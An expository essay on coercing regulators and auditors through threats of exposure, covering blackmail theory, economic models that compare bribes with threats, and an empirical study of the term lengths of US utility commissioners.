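# Coercion of regulators and auditors through threats of exposure

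## What it means to coerce a regulator or auditor by threatening exposure

Coercing someone by threat of exposure means threatening to publish damaging information unless they act against their duty. The target may be a regulator (an official or agency that enforces rules on an industry) or an auditor (a person or firm that checks another's accounts, conduct or claims and reports to third parties). The coercion also harms depositors, patients and shareholders, who act on what regulators and auditors tell them. Frontier AI evaluators, who test the most capable AI models from outside the developer or check the developer's safety claims, do similar work.

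Scholars usually discuss such failures as capture, in which a regulator or auditor serves the party it oversees instead of the public. Most of that literature concerns inducements, such as money, a job, access or future work offered for a favourable decision. Threats have had less attention, though the idea is old. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) point out in *Plata o Plomo?* that Jeremy Bentham wrote a chapter called "Bribery and terrorism compared". Adam Smith warned that a member of parliament who thwarted the monopolists would face "the most infamous abuse and detraction", however honest or high-ranking he was.

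### The duty and its neglect

A regulator must look for breaches of the rules it enforces, decide each case on the evidence and the law, and act on the decision. An auditor has the narrower duty of gathering enough evidence to form an opinion on the client's claims, then reporting that opinion honestly to people who cannot check the claims themselves. The relationship between auditor and client is awkward from the start because the client usually pays for a report meant to serve those readers.

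An inspector can neglect these duties without forging a document, for example by dropping a breach she has already found. An auditor can soften "the company overstated its revenue" into a remark about how hard revenue is to estimate. A report can come out a month after the sale or vote it should have informed. Neglect is hardest to detect when the inspector chose not to look, because no early draft contains a finding that the final version omits. All of this also happens for innocent reasons, such as understaffing or an honest change of mind, so a mild report does not prove that anyone applied pressure.

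### The parts of an exposure threat

An exposure threat is a threat to reveal or publicise damaging material, true or false, unless the target does what the coercer wants. The coercer may find the material by chance or through opposition research, the systematic search for material that could damage a person or organisation. Either way, the material becomes leverage, which is something the coercer holds or controls that makes a threat damaging to the target. A bluff can work as well as real material if the target believes it. In *Blackmail*, the legal theorist Mitchell Berman (2011) compares the bluffer to a robber whose gun is unloaded but who still commits the wrong of coercion.

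The material becomes a threat through a conditional demand that links the harm, explicitly or implicitly, to a particular official act. A company that threatens a regulator or an auditor is more likely to want an act or an omission than the money that discussions of blackmail tend to assume. Such demands fit the broader pattern in Verdict's column *What's Wrong with Blackmail?* (2019), which treats blackmail as one form of coercion, in which someone threatens to do something within their power unless another person carries out their orders.

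Exposure harms the target through the people who learn of it, such as a spouse, an employer, a licensing body or newspaper readers. How much it harms her depends on her circumstances, and a fact that can ruin one official may interest no one when it concerns another. Dal Bó and colleagues note that an official who doesn't fear for herself may still give way because an attack would discredit her cause or bring in a successor with a different agenda.

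A coercer's promise of silence seems hard to trust, since he can keep a copy of the material and no court will enforce the bargain. The legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh argues, as Berman reports, that making blackmail a crime makes the promise more believable, because a blackmailer who has struck a deal then has an offence of his own to hide.

An auditor who signs a clean report under pressure gives the company something new to expose, which may be worse than what it already had on her and which it can use when next year's audit begins. George Fletcher, another legal theorist, argued that blackmail is wrong because this prospect of repeated demands creates a relationship of dominance and submission. Berman replies with the case of a judicial nominee who once smoked marijuana and needs to hide it only until the confirmation vote, after which the blackmailer has no leverage. A single inspection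 may be like that, but an annual audit gives the company a reason to repeat the threat each year.

Targets also tend not to go to the authorities because, as Verdict observes, they would rather comply than see the threat carried out. This makes it hard to know how common such threats are. Richard Posner, a judge and economist, guessed from the scarcity of reported blackmail cases that the crime is rare. Berman guessed it was more likely that blackmail is fairly common and that victims pay, because a rational blackmailer sets a price low enough to make reporting unattractive.

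### Other kinds of ruin, and threats that nobody utters

Exposure is only one way to ruin an official. Dal Bó and colleagues distinguish media smear campaigns, legal harassment and physical violence. They write about public officials, but the first two also apply readily to auditors. A lawsuit requires no secret, and its cost and length hurt the target even if she wins. A criminal referral depends on a prosecutor, who may decline to act on it. A threat to the target's career depends on someone who can dismiss her or refuse to hire her later. Independent auditors may also need liability insurance, which repeated claims, even weak ones, can make expensive or impossible to get.

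Exposure is easier than most of these methods. The economist Steven Shavell, whom Berman quotes, remarked that mailing a photograph takes almost no effort and that the sender can usually stay anonymous. In practice the methods overlap, since a lawsuit puts allegations on the public record and a leaked file can prompt a criminal referral.

Any of these threats can also work without anyone voicing it. Rafael Di Tella, one of the economists behind *Plata o Plomo?*, told ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, that he had known good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. He and his co-authors had watched regulators push reforms against powerful interests and then face heavy personal costs, often without their own party's support. He said a regulator with no interest in bribes still thinks about what might happen to her family, and so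 avoids hurting the incumbents. This account is one economist's recollection, not a measurement.

A company can silently threaten a regulator or auditor through the way it treated their predecessor. This is harder to prove than an explicit threat, which may leave a letter or a witness, because an outsider will struggle to connect the predecessor's wrecked career to the successor's caution. If the company meant the predecessor's treatment as a warning, it still made a conditional demand. If it didn't, and the successor is merely nervous, there was no coercion, though the public may lose just as much.

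### One file, three uses

Suppose a company discovers that its auditor, some years ago, concealed a shareholding in another client. The story is true and the company has the documents. It could do any of the following:

- (a) publish the file and ask for nothing;
- (b) tell the auditor that the file will stay in a drawer if this year's report is clean;
- (c) never mention the file, and offer the auditor a well-paid job if the report is clean.

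Publishing the file is scrutiny, because people who rely on the auditor learn something relevant about her, she can answer in public, and she gains nothing by distorting her report. The company may be acting out of spite and the disclosure may hurt her, but the law generally allows it. Levy (2007) argues in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* that this is because society values freedom of speech more than freedom from emotional injury. Whether publication is only scrutiny does depend on the details. If the story were false, the company would be defaming her. If the company published it straight after a hostile report, the next auditor might well take that as an unspoken threat.

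The offer of silence is coercion, even though the file's contents have not changed, because the auditor's opinion now decides whether the documents come out. The documents' truth does not excuse the company, and it strengthens the threat, because the auditor could rebut a lie but cannot rebut accurate documents. The offer also harms the public, which does not learn about the shareholding and can no longer rely on the accounts.

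The job is an inducement. *Corruption Law After McDonnell* (Gilchrist, 2016) summarises most corruption statutes as forbidding public officials to take or demand a thing of value, with corrupt intent, in exchange for letting it influence an official act. Other rules apply to private auditors. The company could also leave the condition unsaid, as it could with a threat. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Implicit Corruption in the Chinese Consumer Debt Industry?* describes relationships in which a private party gives officials something of value and they use their power to help it, without any express agreement.

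A job offer differs from a threat of exposure because an auditor who turns down the job is no worse off than before, whereas one who refuses to sign under threat loses her reputation. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that a proposal is a threat if it would put the recipient below her expected baseline, where "expected" covers both what would normally happen and what morality requires. The distinction is less clear if the company had been about to publish anyway, because its silence is then a favour and the deal starts to resemble a bribe. The legal scholar James Lindgren has argued that one principle underlies bribery, extortion by public officials and blackmail, and that this partly explains why lawyers find extortion and bribery so hard to tell apart.

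The test, then, is whether harm to the auditor depends on what she reports, but it needs a limit because many legitimate demands are also conditional. *Extortion*, from the online casebook H2O, says that telling a debtor to pay what he owes or face a lawsuit is not extortion. Likewise, a company may tell its auditor to correct an arithmetical error or face a complaint to her professional body, because the complaint concerns the error itself. Threatening to expose her old shareholding is different, because the shareholding has no bearing on whether this year's revenue figure is correct.

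### The puzzle of blackmail

Publishing a true fact is generally lawful, and so is asking somebody for money, but threatening to publish unless the other person pays is generally a crime. Legal theorists have argued over this for decades. Berman explains that whether a threat is permissible normally depends on whether the threatened act is. A person who may do something may therefore threaten to do it as part of ordinary bargaining, but blackmail is an exception. Whether a demand for a clean audit report counts in the same way as a demand for money depends on the statute.

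One response is to deny that there is much of a puzzle. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, sets out Michael Clark's version. It is legal to be drunk and legal to be in charge of a car, and nobody finds it paradoxical that doing both at once is illegal. Clark sees blackmail as a single act, a demand backed by a threat. This is a fair point, but other combinations of lawful acts are legal, so we still need to explain what is wrong with this one.

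Lindgren's influential 1984 article explains blackmail as a triangle of blackmailer, victim and a third party who would want the information. The blackmailer bargains for his own gain "with someone else's leverage or bargaining chips". A union leader who threatens a strike unless the employer pays him personally is likewise using his members' leverage for himself. In the audit example, the leverage belongs to the auditor's professional body, which has a good claim to know about a concealed shareholding, and the company uses it to bargain for a clean report.

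Lindgren's account works well for the shareholding, but less well if the file shows that the auditor is having an affair. Walter Block, a libertarian who wants blackmail legalised, objects that the third party often has no right to the information. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of an employer, who has no right to know a worker's sexual orientation. Berman adds that if using another person's bargaining chip is wrong, Lindgren has to explain why it is acceptable to waste the chip by saying nothing. Lindgren conceded that the moral basis of his theory was obscure.

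Berman's own answer depends on the blackmailer's beliefs. He argues that it is wrong to harm someone knowingly unless one reasonably believes, after serious thought, that the harm is justified. Disclosing a secret can therefore be right for one person and wrong for another. Reaching an honest belief that the secret should be made public takes some moral effort, and someone who was ready to keep it in exchange for something had little reason to make that effort. His offer is evidence that it would be wrong for him to disclose the secret, and threatening to do wrong is coercion.

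This seems right for the audit. A company that sincerely thought its auditor unfit would report her, and would hardly want her signature on its accounts. Berman admits that the inference can fail. He imagines a man who believes that a betrayed wife should know, but who tries to sell his silence because his child needs an emergency operation. A company's beliefs are even harder to determine than one man's, because the employee who compiled the file and the executive who used it may have believed different things.

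Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, traces the remaining hard cases to an intuition that a person who causes a justified harm is still culpable if his purpose was to inflict it. He thinks lawmakers misapply this intuition. The debate continues in Dominiak and Wysocki's *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail* (2026).

Much of the puzzle disappears when the target is a regulator or auditor. Berman notes in passing that the character of a proposal can also depend on the act it demands, and the standard case is puzzling partly because anyone may ask for money. But no one may ask an auditor for a clean report regardless of the evidence, because she has no right to give it, so the demand is wrong whatever one thinks about the threat. The theories matter most in a rarer case, where the accounts are sound and the company, afraid of a hostile auditor, threatens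 to release the file unless she says so. The company is then demanding the correct report. Lindgren would still object that it is using the professional body's claim to the information as leverage, and Berman that its willingness to suppress the file undercuts any claim that it thought disclosure was right.

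## How threats differ from bribes: the formal models

Economists usually model an interest group's influence over an official as a trade, in which the group pays for a favour. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews this literature and lists coercive pressure as one of several alternatives to the standard model. Di Tella told ProMarket that adding threats is a small change for the modeller, who gives a threat a negative sign where a bribe had a positive one. The results change a good deal, because a threat can hurt officials who would never take a bribe, and because the group has to spend resources on it only when it fails.

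### One offer, with a bribe and a threat

*Plata o Plomo?*, by Dal Bó and colleagues, models a single offer that pairs a bribe with a threat. The title means "silver or lead", the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials between taking a bribe and being shot. In the model, the threat can also be a smear campaign or a lawsuit.

An interest group wants a favour, worth π to the group, from an official who earns a wage w. The group offers her a bribe b if she agrees and threatens her with harm p if she refuses. Agreeing also has a downside of size c for her, which may be guilt, the effort of keeping the deal secret or the risk of being caught. She cannot negotiate, and she believes both the promise and the threat.

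If she agrees she ends up with w + b − c, and if she refuses she ends up with w − p. So she agrees when

w + b − c ≥ w − p

The wage appears on both sides and cancels, leaving b + p ≥ c, so the bribe and the threat add together. If agreeing costs the official 10, the group can win her agreement with a bribe of 10, a threat of 10, or any combination that totals 10.

Some officials cannot agree whatever the offer. They make up a share 1 − γ of the total. They may be incorruptible, or a superior or a journalist may happen to be watching them. The group cannot tell in advance who they are, so it makes everyone the same offer. It then pays the bribe only to the officials who yield and carries out the punishment only on those who refuse:

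expected profit = γ × (π − cost of the bribe) − (1 − γ) × cost of the punishment

A group therefore uses very few resources when its threat works. Dal Bó and colleagues give a violent example from Colombia. In June 2002 the FARC guerrillas demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two mayors were dead. León Valencia, a former guerrilla turned political analyst, called it "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic".

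### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that agreeing costs the official c = 10 and that a share γ = 0.8 of officials are able to agree. Suppose also that delivering a bribe of size b costs the group βb²/2 and inflicting harm of size p costs it ρp²/2, where β and ρ measure how difficult bribing and punishing are, and both start at 1. Because b and p are squared, each extra unit costs more than the last, as it would if large bribes were harder to hide than small ones.

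With bribes alone, the group has to offer the full 10. That costs it 50, so it seeks only favours worth 50 or more.

When the group can make threats, it raises p until one more unit would add as much to its expected spending on punishments as it would save on bribes, which happens when 0.2p = 0.8b. Because p and b must also add up to 10, the group threatens harm of 8 and offers a bribe of 2. If it does this to ten officials, eight yield and two refuse. The eight bribes cost the group 2 each, or 16 in total, and the two punishments cost 32 each, or 64 in total. The group spends 80 on eight favours, or 10 per favour, so it now pursues any favour worth 10 or more.

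If a friendly newspaper will print anything, so that threats cost a quarter as much, ρ falls to 0.25. The group then makes a threat of 9.4, offers a bribe of only 0.6 and pursues any favour worth about 2.9 or more.

| What the group can use | Bribe | Threat | Smallest favour worth pursuing | What an official with a wage of 20 ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 10 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
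| Threats only | 0 | 10 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Both, with threats four times cheaper | 0.6 | 9.4 | 2.9 | 10.6 |

An outsider looking at these ten officials would see two attacks, both on people who had refused. The decisions of the eight who yielded would look ordinary. If real cases are similar, a count of published smears mostly measures threats that failed.

### What changes once threats are possible

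When only bribes are possible, an honest official who refuses one keeps her wage and loses nothing. In the example with both bribes and threats, she loses 8 by refusing. The reformers Di Tella recalled, who suffered heavily for opposing powerful interests, were in much the same position.

Their refusals do make coercion more expensive, however. In the example, if five officials in ten refuse instead of two, the smallest favour worth pursuing rises from 10 to 25 and the threat falls from 8 to 5, because the group has to carry out many more punishments. If only one in twenty refuses, the smallest favour falls to 2.5. Honest officials therefore protect their colleagues, but take the punishment themselves. Refusals have no such effect when the group uses only bribes, because a refused bribe costs it nothing.

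Bribes also shrink, from 10 to 2 in the example. Dal Bó and colleagues think this may help explain the economist Gordon Tullock's puzzle of why interest groups seem to spend so little on politics compared with what they get out of it. Officials may sell favours cheaply because they are also afraid. Other economists have built models in which little money changes hands even without threats, but this possibility is still a reason to be cautious about treating small gifts and modest job offers as evidence of little pressure. Threats are also more wasteful than bribes, because a bribe at least leaves the official with the money, whereas nobody gains directly from her ruin.

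In an earlier stage of the model, people decide whether to apply for public office. Each person could earn a private salary equal to her ability, and the government hires the most able applicant. An official with a wage of 20 who faces an active group ends up with 12 whether she yields (20 + 2 − 10) or refuses (20 − 8). Anyone who could earn more than 12 elsewhere stays away, so the most able applicant has an ability of 12. With bribes alone, the most able applicant would have had an ability of 20. Dal Bó and colleagues mention Michael Portillo, a British politician who had spoken about past homosexual relationships and who hesitated to run for the Conservative Party leadership in 2001 because he feared a smear campaign.

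The Portillo example also shows that the model fits exposure badly in one respect, because it assumes the group can harm every official equally, as it could with a gun. A threat of exposure works only on someone who has a secret or about whom the public would believe a lie. Such threats should therefore discourage people with something to hide more than they discourage able people in general. That could improve the quality of officials if the secrets are relevant to the job, such as a past fraud. If the secrets are private, like Portillo's, the public loses good candidates without any benefit.

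Most anti-corruption rules restrict inducements. Gift bans stop officials from accepting presents, and cooling-off periods make them wait after leaving office before joining the industry they regulated. De Chiara and Schwarz, who model the revolving door and hidden payments, note that economists often regard the two as substitutes. Threats are another substitute. In the worked example, a perfect gift ban that made every bribe impossible would move the group to the "threats only" row of the table. The smallest favour worth pursuing would rise only from 10 to 12.5, and the threat would grow from 8 to 10. If the group could only use bribes, the same ban would end its influence.

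So a gift ban still does some good in the model, but officials who face a determined group are worse off under it. Making punishment harder works better here. If punishing an official cost the group four times as much, the smallest favour worth pursuing would rise to 25 and the threat would fall to 5. Those sizes depend on the invented numbers, but the directions hold in the general model. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest better courts and independent media as ways to make private coercion harder. (Legal immunity for officials is another possibility, though in their model it can help or hurt depending on how good the courts are.)

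Reducing the official's discretion also helps in the model, since the group leaves her alone once the most she could give it is worth less than its costs. In the example, the group threatens an official who controls favours worth 11 but not one who controls favours worth 9. Some officials, however, need discretion to do their jobs. There is little reason to threaten a bank supervisor who cannot close a bank on her own judgement, but that limit also makes it hard for her to supervise effectively.

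Dal Bó and colleagues also show how a country could get stuck with low-quality officials. Such officials enforce the law poorly, which makes threats easier to use, which keeps able people out of office. A country that starts with good enforcement can keep able officials and see few threats. If so, a temporary crackdown on coercion could have permanent effects. They prove only that these outcomes are possible under certain assumptions about how law enforcement affects officials' pay-offs.

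### When every politician is honest

Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, had already removed bribes altogether. All the politicians in their model are honest, and interest groups can only threaten them. Without such groups, the wish for re-election is enough to make politicians choose good policy in every situation. Once "nasty" groups can harass them, they choose it in only some situations. An honest and able leader may therefore adopt a bad policy or delay a needed reform.

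A simplified example, again not from the paper, shows how this could happen. A minister gains 6 in public support if she orders an ordinary product recall, and 15 if she orders one after a widely reported death. The manufacturer can do her 10 worth of harm, so she orders the recall after the death but ignores the ordinary defect. Someone who saw only the recall might think that threats did not influence her.

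Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public will want to make it harder for groups to apply pressure. It will also want to give people in power some rents, meaning rewards beyond what is needed to get them to do the job, presumably because a politician who has more to lose at an election will put up with more harassment to win it. They suggest that political parties exist partly to serve this purpose.

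Their most surprising conclusion is that a rational public may decide to ignore negative reports about a politician's personal life. If the public doesn't react to a smear, threatening one gives much less leverage. Similarly, a popular official in the 2006 model suffers less from a given attack. In the worked example, if public indifference halved the damage from every smear, the harm the official has to fear would fall from 8 to 5, and the smallest favour worth pursuing would rise from 10 to 25, twice the figure under a perfect gift ban.

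Voter indifference to scandal gives regulators only limited protection. Voters would be foolish to ignore a report that a regulator owned shares in a company she was inspecting, and a coercer can choose to threaten her with exactly that. Indifference also does not help a regulator who fears her husband finding out. And voters cannot credibly promise in advance to be uninterested in a scandal, particularly as each of them loses nothing by reading about it.

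Most regulators and auditors don't face elections. Indifference to their secrets from ministers, employers and licensing bodies would protect them, and these people are few enough to adopt a policy and stick to it. If an agency never dismisses inspectors over their private lives, a threat to expose those private lives is much less useful to a coercer.

Dal Bó and Di Tella also say that the public may prefer "strong" leaders, who can withstand pressure. This seems right, but a leader who can ignore smears can probably ignore accurate criticism too. By contrast, the official in Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) makes inefficient decisions simply to avoid criticism, even without a threat.

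### Would the coercer really do it?

The 2003 and 2006 models both assume that the official believes the threat. This is a big assumption, especially for threats of exposure.

A group can exchange a bribe for a favour at the same moment, but it punishes an official only after she has refused. By then, punishing her takes resources and can't secure the favour. If the group will never deal with her again, it has no reason to carry out the threat, and an official who understands this can refuse safely.

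The company also loses its leverage over the auditor when it publishes the file, because she no longer has exposure to fear. She then has much less reason to hide the company's demand from the police.

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who demands money, can carry out his threat only once, and cannot commit either to carrying it out or to refraining. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, he gets nothing, because the victim knows he would not do it.

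If the blackmailer would benefit from carrying out his threat, perhaps because a newspaper would pay for the story, the victim believes that he will publish but doubts that paying him will stop him. Suppose they both know the last day on which he can demand money. On that day he will publish whether or not she pays, so she doesn't pay. Both can foresee this the day before, so he has no later payment to wait for, and she doesn't pay then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so he publishes without receiving anything from her. She can keep him quiet only if their dealings have no fixed end, by making a stream of payments so that he always has a reason to wait for the next one.

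An annual audit with no end date resembles the second situation, except that the auditor gives clean reports instead of money. This suggests that a fixed term for auditors would weaken such threats, though that may not hold in practice, because few people reason backwards from the last day as strictly as the model assumes. A fixed term would not protect the auditor, since the company in the model publishes her secret anyway, but it would help the people who rely on her report.

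In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016) uses a related distinction to decide which threats the law should forbid. He argues that a threat of lawful action is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened action would not have happened if making threats had been impossible. A company makes a contrived threat if it would publish the file only to back up its demand, but gives a warning if it was going to publish anyway. The company making a contrived threat also has trouble being believed, because it has no separate reason to publish.

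Doubt about whether the coercer will keep quiet can be as important as doubt about whether he will act. A small addition to the 2006 model, which is not in the paper, makes this clearer. Let r be the chance that the material comes out if the official refuses, and q the chance that it comes out even if she complies. She then agrees when

b ≥ c − (r − q)p

Only the gap between r and q helps the coercer. Suppose she puts r at 0.9 and q at 0.3. A threat of 8 then has the same effect as a certain loss of 4.8, and the bribe needed to persuade her rises from 2 to 5.2. If she thinks the file will leak whatever she does, the threat has no effect on her, even if the contents would end her career. A coercer who has already shown the file to several colleagues, or who is known to be careless with documents, therefore has less leverage.

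Repeated demands also weaken the threat by increasing the target's loss from giving in. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion differs from ordinary bargaining, points out that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages further threats. The same is true of a demand for a clean report. Suppose an auditor would lose 30 from exposure and 10 from each false report she signs. She might sign one report, but if she expects the company to make the same demand every year for four years, her total loss from signing would be 40, and she should refuse at the outset. However, she may not foresee the later demands until she has signed the first report.

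An attack can also backfire. If the public knows that a company attacks only the regulators who refuse its demands, then an attack is a sign that the regulator is honest. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2006 paper, but reply that smears keep their power as long as the public cannot tell where they came from. An independent journalist or prosecutor might be behind the accusation, so people raise their estimate of the official's guilt at least a little. They cite research on Italy which found that judicial investigations can lower the re-election chances of the legislators under suspicion. This reply is good for anonymous leaks but poor for lawsuits, where the company's name is on the claim.

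### Reputation with the next target

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005), by the same three economists as the 2006 model, addresses the credibility problem. It models a pressure group that deals with one official after another. The group might be an industry lobby that wants a permit for a harmful project in each official's region. Each official can see how the group treated the officials before her, but not whether it is "tough" (it always punishes a refusal) or "weak" (it punishes only when it gains from doing so).

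A weak group can gain from punishing an early refusal, even though it gets nothing from that official. If it let the refusal pass, every later official would know that it was weak and would hold out for a full bribe. Punishing the refusal keeps them unsure whether the group is weak. This matters less as fewer officials remain, so near the end a weak group punishes refusals only some of the time. It never punishes the last official, because there are no later officials to influence.

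Their numerical example has ten officials. Giving in costs each official 3, being punished would cost her 1.3, and punishing her would cost the group 1. If the officials initially believe there is a one in ten chance that the group is tough (an assumed figure that fits the reported pattern), the first six each accept a bribe of 1.7, which is 3 minus the full 1.3. The last four get about 2.1, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.9. Nobody refuses, so the group never punishes anyone. Its reputation saves it a lot of money, even though there is a nine in ten chance that it is not tough.

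This also answers the objection that publication uses up the leverage. Publishing one auditor's file uses up that file, but the company may hold another on the next auditor, who has now seen that it carries out its threats. The threatener in Shavell and Spier's model has only one victim, so he gets no such benefit. Threats should therefore be most believable when they come from companies that deal with many officials or auditors over many years, and much less believable from someone with a grudge and a single inspection to get through.

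Dal Bó and colleagues show that reputation has some value even if there are only two officials and almost no suspicion that the group is tough. In the classic model of reputation by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, which has no bribes, a weak player with so little reputation and so few opponents would gain nothing. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, the group can adjust its bribe by small amounts, so even slight fear lets it pay slightly less. With two officials, the same costs as before and a one in a hundred suspicion of toughness, the first official accepts 2.98 instead of 3, so a new company with one regulator has little to gain from looking dangerous.

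If the threatened punishment is severe enough, the official pays the group. When the harm in the example is 4 instead of 1.3 and is certain if she refuses, she would grant the favour and also pay the group 1. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that lobbies and mafias may differ only in degree, at least mathematically, with the mafia able to do more harm at less cost.

The models also yield a testable prediction that, if reputation matters, pressure groups will pay extra for people with known contacts in the media and the courts, or with a record of carrying out attacks, because hiring them makes threats more believable. A company that hires an opposition research firm famous for ruining people may frighten officials before the firm has found anything. But a company may also hire such a firm for its ordinary research, so the hiring alone does not prove much.

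The reputation model has a weakness when applied to exposure, because it assumes that each official sees everything that happened before, including the offers her predecessors refused. In practice, she may see only that a newspaper ran a story about her predecessor. If she doesn't know that he refused a demand, the story gives her no reason to become more obedient.

The company could make sure the next official knows it was behind the story, but then the public may find out too and the attack may backfire. It needs the official to recognise its work while everyone else thinks the story came from an independent journalist. Industry gossip might achieve this, since regulators and auditors talk to one another and voters don't hear them. This is still harder to manage than the model implies, and it should be hardest where the officials are new or scattered.

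Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas, two economists who study organised crime, proposed a different solution in a 1997 model. As Dal Bó and colleagues describe it, the extorter makes his threats believable by spending money in advance. Once a gang has hired and armed its men, using them on one more victim costs little. The investment makes sense only if the gang can recover it from enough victims.

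Media ownership could work in the same way for a company. Dal Bó and colleagues note that seven of the eight largest industrial groups in Russia in the 1990s had significant media interests, and they quote *The Economist*'s remark that such tycoons could "stain the reputation of any minister they choose". A group that owns a newspaper doesn't have to persuade an editor to run a story, and a minister can fear the group even if it bought the newspaper for other reasons.

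Konrad and Skaperdas (1998), in *Extortion*, studied gangs that demand money from shops. They found that gangs can destroy property even when everyone behaves rationally, and *The market for extortions* (2001) credits their work with explaining why victims sometimes refuse to pay. They also found that gangs may become more active when the police provide more protection. The comparison with regulators is imperfect, because a gang that burns down shops destroys the source of its income, while a company that smears an inspector does not. Still, the finding about police protection is a reason not to assume that protecting officials more would reduce threats.

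The hardest question about all these models is whether they describe what coercers do or only what would benefit them. Dal Bó and colleagues faced this question when they applied their reputation model to Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who took bribes from defendants. Two men he had sentenced to death, neither of whom had bribed him, asked for a new trial, arguing that his corruption in other cases had given him a reason to be harsh with them. The legal scholar Ian Ayres agreed, partly because a judge known to be severe with defendants who don't pay can demand larger bribes.

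Posner, who heard the case on appeal, replied that an incentive to favour the prosecution did not mean that Maloney had favoured it more than he would have anyway. Ayres found it strange that a founder of the economic analysis of law would doubt that incentives affect behaviour. The Supreme Court later reversed the appeal court's decision but did not consider the argument about reputation.

Dal Bó and colleagues believe their model settles the dispute in Ayres's favour. It does show that a corrupt judge could gain by punishing defendants who don't pay, even if he had only a short time left on the bench. That is a good reason to reopen the cases, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether Maloney gave these two defendants a harsher trial than an honest judge would have.

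## Statistical studies of regulators who fear criticism or a fight

Successful threats leave little trace, so economists have checked whether regulators with more reason to fear criticism or a political fight are more lenient with the firms they oversee.

### Keeping the firms quiet

In 1972 the economist George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" for the behaviour of regulators who pacify firms in the hope of a job in the industry. By the time Leaver wrote, laws largely prevented such moves, so she studied regulators' broader worry about how professional peers and other employers will judge them. She quotes a British health service manager who, after nearly 20 years, did not intend "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

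In her model, a regulator must be either tough or generous with a firm. The right decision is to be tough if the firm's costs are low and generous if they are high. The firm knows its costs, but the regulator has only an estimate, and some regulators estimate better than others. The regulator wants to decide correctly, but also wants outsiders to think well of her ability. The firm makes it known that it will publicise the mistake if the regulator is tough when costs are high, and that it will stay quiet if the regulator is generous.

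A hypothetical example illustrates why this works. Suppose able regulators are right 90% of the time, less able ones are right 60% of the time, and there are equally many of each. Outsiders start by putting the chance that a given regulator is able at 50%, and a generous decision leaves that estimate unchanged. A tough decision raises it to 60% if she turns out to be right and lowers it to 20% if the firm shows that she was wrong.

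A less able regulator who thinks costs are low has a 60% chance of being right. If she is tough, outsiders' belief in her will average 44% (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20), so generosity is safer for her reputation. For an able regulator who also thinks costs are low, the average is 56%, and she has no reason to be generous.

If the less able regulator cares enough about those six points, she sometimes lets off a firm that she suspects has low costs. She can't do so every time, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, which would tempt her to be tough. In equilibrium, the more she cares about her reputation, the more often she lets such firms off.

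The bias depends on the firm staying silent about lenient mistakes. If someone publicised those too, a less able regulator who ignored an estimate of low costs would average only 36%, so she would do better to follow the estimate.

This pressure is much milder than a threat of exposure, because it is legal and the firm uses only true information about the decision itself. If regulators give way even to this, they would probably give way to a threat to reveal something worse, though Leaver did not test that.

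### Longer terms and more reviews

In the United States, state public utility commissions control what electricity companies may charge. A company may collect enough revenue to cover its running costs and earn a fair return on its assets. If its costs fall after the commission has set its rates, it keeps the difference until a formal rate review. The commission can be tough by starting a review or generous by doing nothing. A review makes the company's cost figures public, so outsiders can judge whether the commission was right to start it. They learn much less when the commission does nothing.

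Leaver compares commissions whose members serve terms of different lengths. A commissioner with a long term lives with the results of her decisions for years before she needs another job, so she should give less weight to her reputation. Under the paper's formula, a six-year term cuts that weight by about a third compared with a four-year term, assuming an interest rate of 10%. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews, especially when companies' costs have been falling.

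The theory that companies capture regulators with bribes predicts the opposite. Longer terms should mean fewer reviews, because a company with years to build trust with a commissioner should find it cheaper to buy her cooperation.

Her data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of those states changed their terms, four of them to shorter ones. Pennsylvania made the biggest cut, from ten years to five. In the five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In the 24 states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell from 57% to 25%. The fall was 26 percentage points larger where terms had changed. With so few states, the estimate is imprecise (its standard error is about 15 points) and significant only at the 10% level.

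She also looked at a longer period, in which eleven states shortened their terms. The share of companies under review was again about 26 points lower after the change.

Her regressions adjust for differences between companies, commissions and states. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the predicted chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most steeply and zero for those whose costs had risen most steeply, as the squawk model predicts. This contrast was not significant in the simplest models that compared each company only with itself over time. That is a weakness because those models remove fixed differences between companies.

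Households also paid less where regulators' terms were longer, by 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year. Leaver converts this to a saving of about $20.50 a year for an average household, but that would require the household to use nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which seems high. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be less than $7.

These figures come from the 2007 working paper. The published version (Leaver 2009, *American Economic Review*) also reports that longer terms were associated with more reviews and lower household bills.

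### Is it fear of criticism?

Leaver rejects the capture explanation because longer terms did not reduce reviews in any of her tests. She is rightly more cautious about her own explanation, because the data contain no record of a company criticising a commissioner or threatening to.

Companies can also start reviews, usually to ask for higher rates, and the yearbooks she used often do not record who started one. But household bills went down with longer terms, and they should have gone up if companies had simply asked for more reviews where terms were longer.

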